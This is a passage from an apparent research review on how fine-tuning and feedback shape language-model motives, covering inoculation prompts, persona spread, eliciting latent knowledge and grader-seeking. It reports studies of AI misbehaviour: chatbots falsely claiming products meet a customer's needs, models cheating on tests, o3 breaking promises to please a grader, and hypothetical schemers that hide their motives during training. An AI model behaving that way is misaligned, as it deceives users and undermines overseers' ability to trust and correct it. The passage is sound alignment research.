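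Several results support this explanation. Irrelevant instructions had no such effect, even when they were worded similarly to an effective one. In another test, the researchers first taught a smaller model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. The instruction "You are Bob" then worked about as well as mentioning Spanish directly. The same approach worked less well with Alice, a character who writes in capitals.

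The method also helps against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly much more widely. For example, models that learn to write insecure code may start to express hostility to humans. When the training examples included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared, although the model still learned to write insecure code.

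Inoculation needs no disambiguating examples, but someone has to know which trait is unwanted and describe it well. Some later instructions can bring the trait back, and it occasionally appears without one. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 learn to write in capitals less strongly. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, though they cite work that found a similar approach useful in reinforcement learning. For the dispatch problems, the equivalent would be to tell the model during training that it always picks the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues used no such instructions, so it is unknown whether the model would then follow the Charter as a general habit.

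### How far a learned behaviour spreads

The instruction present during training also affects how widely a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery and constantly mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. They measured how narrow each behaviour stayed by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. They also compared the model's internal state under each prompt with its state under the default prompt.

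The further a model's state was from its default when it learned a behaviour, the less that behaviour tended to spread. The correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether closeness to the default was a cause, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. Flattery that it later learned under the playful prompt spread much further, and the narrowness score fell from 26.0 to 5.6. This account also fits inoculation, since a prompt about an evil assistant probably puts the model far from its default state.

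They also used the idea to contain bad behaviour, by adding a penalty during training for changing how the model responds in a reference state. In a reinforcement learning task where the model could cheat on its tests, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

For a behaviour learned without special prompts, the spread turns out to be fairly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured how often such answers appeared in others. The two rates follow a straight line after a standard transformation:

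$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how readily the behaviour spreads. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation mostly moved a model along the line, so these changes reduced the spread only by also weakening the behaviour in the trained subject.

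Changing which layers could learn altered the slope for unsafe advice. For models trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. Suppose 10 per cent of home-repair replies are unsafe when 50 per cent of medical replies are. If the medical rate rises to 84 per cent, the home-repair rate rises to about 26 per cent with the steeper slope and 18 per cent with the shallower one. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers changed, appearing at nearly the same rate in new subjects as in the trained one.

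Good behaviour can spread too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover. But the same fine-tuning can make a model safer or more misaligned depending on when in pretraining the model was saved. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to versions of a model saved at different points. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect switched direction repeatedly from one saved version to the next.

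### Does training change the policies or only choose among them?

The dispatch models kept talking about the Charter after they had largely stopped following it. One possible explanation is that a model contains several policies, or ways of behaving, and that training changes how often each is active without changing the policies themselves. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that work roughly like this. They describe such a model as a weighted mixture:

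$$\pi_w(y\mid x)=\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

The policies $\pi_i$ stay fixed, and training changes only the weights $w_i$, much as HyRe reweights fixed heads.

In the simplest experiment, a small Gemma model learned to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions marked "A" correctly and refuses those marked "B", while Bob does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. At first, the model answered as each character about half the time and got 40 per cent of the questions right under either mark. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on questions marked "A" only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. After that, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose to 63 per cent on "A" and fell to zero on "B", although it could still answer those questions. Training on "B" had the reverse effect.

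The mathematics also covers policies that earn equal rewards, which is the situation in ambiguous training. Let $r_i$ be the average reward of policy $i$ and $\bar R$ the average for the whole mixture. If the weights come from adjustable scores $\eta_i$ through the usual softmax function, gradient ascent changes each score at the rate $w_i(r_i-\bar R)$. For two policies that both earn the highest reward $r^*$, the ratio of their weights changes as

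$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_1}{w_2}=(w_1-w_2)(r^*-\bar R)$$

As long as some other policy earns less, $\bar R$ is below $r^*$ and the more common of the two increases its lead. Reward alone does not distinguish them, so a small initial lead can decide which one dominates.

This might help explain why the Charter documents had a weak effect under reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning on dispatch problems, the Gemma 4 model with those documents chose the cheapest crew in 32 per cent of conflicts and the Charter's crew in 26 per cent. Many of its other answers named another crew or were unreadable, so reinforcement learning had plenty of low-reward behaviour to remove, and the theory predicts that Coin would gain more as a result. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation.

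Barzdukas and colleagues also showed how repeated retraining can fail to fix a problem. They built a model from three policies that answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse those from later years. Training on questions from 2025 made the second policy dominant, and further training on questions from 2026 made the third dominant. Each round fixed the year it covered, but accuracy on questions from 2027 stayed at zero. The researchers planted all these policies using explicit marks in the questions, so the experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how often they arise naturally.

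Inoculation fits this picture fairly well, because the right instruction can bring a suppressed trait back, but the Charter results fit it less well. Baines and colleagues took Gemma models that had read the Charter documents and, at test time, either reminded them that they were AI dispatchers or told them to follow the Charter by name. Neither prompt significantly increased Charter choices, but a full description of the rules did. If a complete Charter policy had remained with a lower weight, its name should have been enough to revive it. The models may have kept their knowledge of the Charter but not a habit of acting on it.

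## Can a few examples separate goodness, rater approval and an assistant stereotype?

In the dispatch experiment, 164 conflicting examples could turn a model from one rule towards the other, and a program could compute the right answer to each. No program can compute the right answers for goodness. To separate goodness from rater approval and an assistant stereotype, developers have to find situations where the three lead to different answers, and then get correct labels for those situations.

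### Three situations

Such situations are not hard to find. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation. In one example, a customer wanted a product with 8K resolution. None of the three on offer had it, but the chatbot claimed that two did, even though it could see the specifications. The table adds two invented situations to this one.

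| Situation | Goodness | Rater approval | Assistant stereotype | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shopper wants 8K resolution, and no product has it | Say that none has it | Claim that one has it | Say that none has it | Approval from the other two |
| A writer asks whether a weak manuscript is ready to send out | Say no, with reasons | Say yes | Say yes, with warm encouragement | Goodness from the other two |
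| A tenant asks what an ordinary clause in a lease means | Explain the clause | Explain the clause | Recommend a lawyer | Stereotype from the other two |

The approval column assumes raters who can't check the specifications, enjoy encouragement and like direct answers. Raters with other habits would change it.

If three heads had learned the three targets exactly, a correct label for the manuscript example would be enough to rule out rater approval and the assistant stereotype, leaving only goodness. Correct labels for the shopper and tenant examples would together do the same. The number of examples is therefore not the main difficulty.

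Ordinary raters would label the lease question correctly, because the answer they approve of is also the good one, so a few of their labels can rule out the stereotype. For the shopper and the writer, the same raters would mark the wrong answer as better, so those labels have to come from someone else.

### Labels from the same raters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe this problem with an AI that guards a diamond. People watch camera footage and label whether the diamond is still there, and a model trains on their labels to answer the same question. The model could learn to report what the AI's internal model of the room implies. It could also learn to be what they call a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude. The human simulator fits the labels because the labels record what people concluded from the footage.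 If people ever make a mistake, it fits the labels better than a model that reports honestly.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves two theorems about this problem. Both assume that an evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The first theorem covers an evaluator that makes mistakes in training. If the pattern of those mistakes is learnable, every agent that earns the most possible reward simulates the evaluator, because an honest agent would lose reward at each mistake. The second covers an evaluator that is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere. If training doesn't favor any of the agents that earn full reward, it may produce either the honest agent or the simulator.

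Their example is a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. These predictions differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. The theorem shows that the model can learn the wrong one, but not how likely this is, which depends on the inductive bias.

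Real models don't predict their raters perfectly, so this example uses a cruder form of approval. The goodness head gives the better answer a higher score, and the approval head gives a higher score to whichever answer looks better to a hurried reader. Raters independently label only cases in which the two heads disagree, and the developers keep the head that matches most of the labels. The table shows the percentage chance that they keep the goodness head.

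| Labels | Raters wrong on 30 per cent of these cases | Raters wrong on 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84 | 32 |
| 25 | 98 | 15 |
| 101 | Over 99.9 | 2 |

More labels help when raters make occasional mistakes, because a majority vote can correct them. But when most raters miss the same flaw, extra labels make the wrong choice more certain.

This is hard to detect from the raters' overall accuracy. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, of which 950 are routine and fit both heads. The other 50 separate the heads, and raters get 30 of those wrong. The raters are right 97 per cent of the time, yet the approval head matches 980 labels and the goodness head matches 970. With ten times as much data of the same kind, the approval head's lead grows from 10 labels to 100.

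Real preference data show a similar pattern. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 label errors among 8,535 pairs (about 2 per cent) in the test set of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. On the mislabelled pairs, aligned models disagreed with the given label 73 to 83 per cent of the time, so they lost marks for choosing the better answer. The count depends on judgement, since all three arbitrators agreed on only 38 of the errors.

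### Better-informed labellers

The obvious remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the rater. Christiano and colleagues consider a person who operates the diamond's security system, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. For written answers, someone could plant a mistake in a proof and record where it is. The label would then be correct even if nearly every rater would miss the mistake.

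Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample, a model that learns to draw the best conclusions any person could draw from the evidence. It would detect every trick that a human operator can think of and so match all the operator's labels, but it would give the wrong answer about a trick that depends on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach the operators more, but training a powerful model may produce some kinds of knowledge more easily than assistants can explain them.

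The team deliberately chose these worst-case counterexamples because it wanted a method that works however capable the model becomes. For a manuscript or a lease, a model that aims for the approval of a careful, well-informed reader may be good enough. Planted mistakes would at least rule out a model that aims for a hurried reader's approval.

Experts can't always provide such labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) measured how much experts agreed when rating AI answers about mental health. It used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when experts agree perfectly and close to 0 when a rating depends mostly on who gave it. The correlation was 0.087 for ratings of how well answers handled boundaries. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. Averaging their ratings could produce a label that none of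 them would defend.

Fluent writing also makes it harder to separate goodness from rater approval. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators trusted well-structured answers, filled in gaps themselves and had trouble noticing contradictions. They also rarely penalised a model for offering related information when it lacked the answer. Experts probably help more by checking a specific claim against a source, as with the product's resolution, than by giving an overall rating.

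### Waiting for the outcome

Some answers that please a rater have consequences that don't. Liang and colleagues therefore asked for the rating later. If $s$ is the true state of the world and $U$ is the customer's eventual benefit, a rating given straight after the conversation reflects

$$\mathbb E_{s\sim b}\,[U(s)]$$

where $b$ is what the customer now believes. The chatbot can raise this by making the customer too optimistic. In their method, a language model simulates what happens after the customer's decision, and the evaluator gives a rating only after seeing the result:

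$$\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

The simulation $P$ doesn't take the conversation as input, so a false claim about the product can't improve the simulated product. The conversation still affects which product the customer chooses, as it should.

Immediately after the conversation, the 200 participants in one study gave almost equal ratings to chatbots trained in the two ways. Then those who had bought something found out whether it met their requirement, and all participants gave another rating.

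| Training signal | First rating (out of 5) | Later rating | Participants' benefit (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

This is close to a direct test of whether approval and goodness can be separated, because one chatbot led to clearly better outcomes even though the first ratings gave no reason to prefer either. The effect also carried over to other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up facts, the original model scored 0.44, a model trained on shopping conversations with immediate ratings scored 0.43, and one trained with simulated outcomes scored 0.50.

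However, outcomes reveal some mistakes better than others. In the human study, participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so they could not have discovered that a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. An assistant stereotype that errs towards caution could therefore do well in such a test. The simulations also included a version in which evaluators saw all the relevant outcomes, which is easy to arrange in a simulated shop but not when the advice is about a career or a medical decision. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their simple simulation may not capture longer and more complicated processes.

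### Evaluators with AI help

When people can't judge an answer and the outcome won't be known in time, they could ask other AI systems for help. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes this approach, known as scalable oversight. People start with a model they already trust, though it is less capable than the one they want to evaluate. They narrow the gap in capability by running many copies of the trusted model, giving it more time or dividing the task into smaller parts. It also helps that checking an answer is often easier than producing it.

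It is unclear how far this can go. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average crowd workers could evaluate research in string theory, and a team of weaker models may have the same problem. Assistants trained on the same preferences may also share the raters' blind spots, as did the reward models that all favoured lists. Planting mistakes is a practical way to check which errors the assistants find before anyone relies on their labels.

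### Is goodness among the candidates?

Even perfect labels can only choose among rules that the model has learned. Pretraining on human text probably provides something close to goodness, because people write constantly about what is honest, kind or fair, and a model that predicts their writing has to represent these ideas. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about facts. A model that predicts what will happen already has to work out what is going on, so the most natural way for it to answer a question may be to translate that understanding into words.

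Some recent measurements support this. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied 66 values taken from the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave, in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They found a direction for each value by comparing a model's internal activity on responses that support the value with its activity on responses that oppose it. They then measured how similar every pair of directions was. These patterns of similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across eight combinations of base model and training method.

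Different models therefore organise values in much the same way, but they learned from similar text and could share the same mistakes. If people often write approvingly of comforting falsehoods, every model may place comfort too close to kindness. A model can also represent a value without acting on it, as the dispatch models did with the Charter.

If a shared network has no usable feature for "true although no rater would notice", adding heads won't create one. This kind of missing feature may have limited HyRe on harmlessness. Christiano and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a very capable model's concepts are so unlike ours that none corresponds neatly to a word like "diamond".

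Developers may be unable to tell from the labels that a candidate is missing. Suppose the heads include one for a hurried reader's approval and one for a careful reader's approval, but none for goodness. If the planted mistakes are ones a careful reader would catch, the second head matches every label. The developers would see a perfect score and might conclude that they had found goodness. Only examples with flaws that careful readers miss would distinguish careful approval from goodness, and those examples are the hardest to label.

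### Mixtures

The table of situations treats the three targets as separate rules, but one model could aim at all of them to different degrees. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that mostly wants to help but does careless work on safety problems because it also has a drive to score well. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* considers the worry that training produces a tangle of drives that happen to lead to high rewards.

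A few clear examples can misjudge a mixture. Suppose a model scores answers with a weight of 0.7 on goodness and 0.3 on approval:

| Answer to the writer | Goodness | Approval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank criticism | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| Softened criticism that omits the main fault | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.79 |
| False praise | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

If a test offered only frank criticism and false praise, the model would choose the frank criticism and appear to aim at goodness. When the softened version is also available, the model chooses that instead. The examples therefore need to include small conflicts as well as blatant ones, as the dispatch problems did by varying the price gap.

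The weights can also depend on the context. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) suggests that a model might do what satisfies users in ordinary chat but reason about the grader in tasks that resemble its training environments. Labels about manuscripts would then provide little evidence about how the model writes code. Developers could weight the heads separately for each kind of task, but they would need a way to tell the kinds apart.

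Changing one part of the mixture may change the others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effect on all 66 values in their set. They then tried to predict these effects in advance. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how training on one affected the other. The best methods, which used the models' internal activity, reached 0.45. Someone who trains a model on a few examples of frank criticism therefore can't tell from the word "frankness" what else will change.

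Rater approval may not be a single target either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one dataset had received ratings across the entire scale. When raters have no real preference about a routine answer, their ratings may depend on the order of the answers or on how each person uses the scale. This inconsistency makes a model less likely to learn to simulate the raters perfectly, but the model can still learn habits they share, such as a liking for encouragement.

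### Motives that produce the same behaviour

Choosing among separate heads is easier than finding out what drives a single trained model. The behavioural selection model is a way of thinking about this problem. Training can only reward what a model does, so a motivation gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses the model to distinguish three kinds of motivation that could all earn close to the highest possible reward:

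- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, or something closely tied to it, such as staying in use after training.
- **Schemers** want something that they can get only later, such as long-term power, and behave well in training so that they keep their influence.
- **Kludges** are collections of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user in chats and passing the tests in code, that together earn a high reward.

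Valuing rater approval is close to fitness-seeking, while an assistant stereotype could be one part of a kludge. Goodness earns the highest reward only if the reward is accurate. Whenever flattery scores better than the truth, training selects against goodness.

The theoretical model isn't enough to predict which motivation emerges, because that also depends on what pretraining made easy to learn and which behaviours the AI happened to try. The theoretical model also leaves out changes that may come from an AI reflecting on its own goals.

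A score-seeking model that can identify the rewarded answer gives the same answer as a good model, so passing the test doesn't favour either explanation. If both explanations are equally likely at the start and both kinds of model always pass, the odds are still even after 20 passes. If a score-seeking model identifies the rewarded answer only 95 per cent of the time, while a good model still always passes, the score-seeking model's chance of passing all 20 tests is 36 per cent. After 20 passes, the probability that the model is a score-seeker then falls from 50 to 26 per cent.

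Models currently make mistakes when guessing what a test rewards. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the test rewards obedience. Near the end of one training run, the models' reasoning about tests was so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Such tests become less useful as models get better at guessing what is rewarded.

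### Changing what the model believes about the grader

Højmark and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the model's beliefs. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe only the preferences and never show an AI acting on them. Both copies must then choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

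They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

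The late version mostly did whatever it believed the grader rewarded, whichever side the leadership was on. To compare such results across behaviours, the team uses the gap in log-odds,

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates under the two sets of documents. The gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. On harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the average gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during the run.

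The method creates a conflict between the grader and another party and records which side the model takes, so nobody needs to know the right answer to a hard question. To check it, the team trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the correct party on short programming tasks. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt works less well, because some models treat the conflict as a trap and so side with the user.

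Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the documents favours one party, and their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. The method also separates the grader's preferences from those of users or developers, but not from goodness. A model that always sided with the leadership might only be trying to please the leadership instead of the grader.

### When a wider range of inputs helps

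Carlsmith argues, more hopefully, that accurate feedback on a wider range of inputs leaves fewer motivations compatible with the training data. Each new kind of input eliminates some rules that had worked by coincidence. For example, feedback on a question about an ordinary lease can rule out always recommending a lawyer, and rewarding criticism of a weak manuscript can rule out praising everything.

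The argument is sound for motives with fixed content, such as the assistant stereotype or a habit of flattery, because they predict particular answers that new examples can contradict. It is much weaker for the motive of pleasing the grader. A model with that motive changes its answers whenever the feedback changes, so accurate feedback on a million new inputs just leads it to give the right answers on those too. Højmark and colleagues make this objection, noting that training can't penalise the strategy of a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants.

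The feedback must also be accurate, because extra training on faulty feedback teaches the model the faults as well. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* makes this point about a hypothetical brain-like AI, whose motives could come to fit its reward function so closely that it exploits every error. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it involves searching for unusual situations and relies on the reward being correct in them.

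Carlsmith treats the possibility that a model is hiding its motives as a separate problem, perhaps the hardest one, and doesn't claim that a wide range of inputs would solve it. If developers could rule that possibility out, he thinks success on held-out inputs would be good evidence about new ones. His example is an AI that could press a button to get more computing power, which would help with most tasks. Developers train it not to press the button, but it has never talked to fans of one American football team. They can keep fans of several other teams out of training and check that the AI leaves the button alone with them too. If it does, there is little reason to expect a different result with fans of the remaining team.

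The same design would work for the writer's manuscript. Developers could train the model on frank answers about manuscripts, then test it on business plans and scientific papers with planted faults. If it pointed out the faults, that would be good evidence that it hadn't just learned to criticise manuscripts. But a model that gives whatever answer it predicts graders will approve of would also pass if it predicts well-informed graders everywhere. To rule that out, the test has to include a flaw that the model predicts its graders will miss but that the developers can check in some other way.

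If developers use such a test to find a problem and then train on its cases, the model may learn the intended rule, or it may learn only that graders can see this kind of flaw, and the same cases can no longer show which. Redwood Research warns that training away the noticeable fitness-seekers may leave motives that are harder to notice, such as a desire to remain in use even if that means less reward. Carlsmith considers it safer to use a detection method only to check finished models, although repeated checks and retraining can eventually select for concealment too. Developers with only a few correctly labelled cases therefore have to decide how many to train on and how many to keep for testing.
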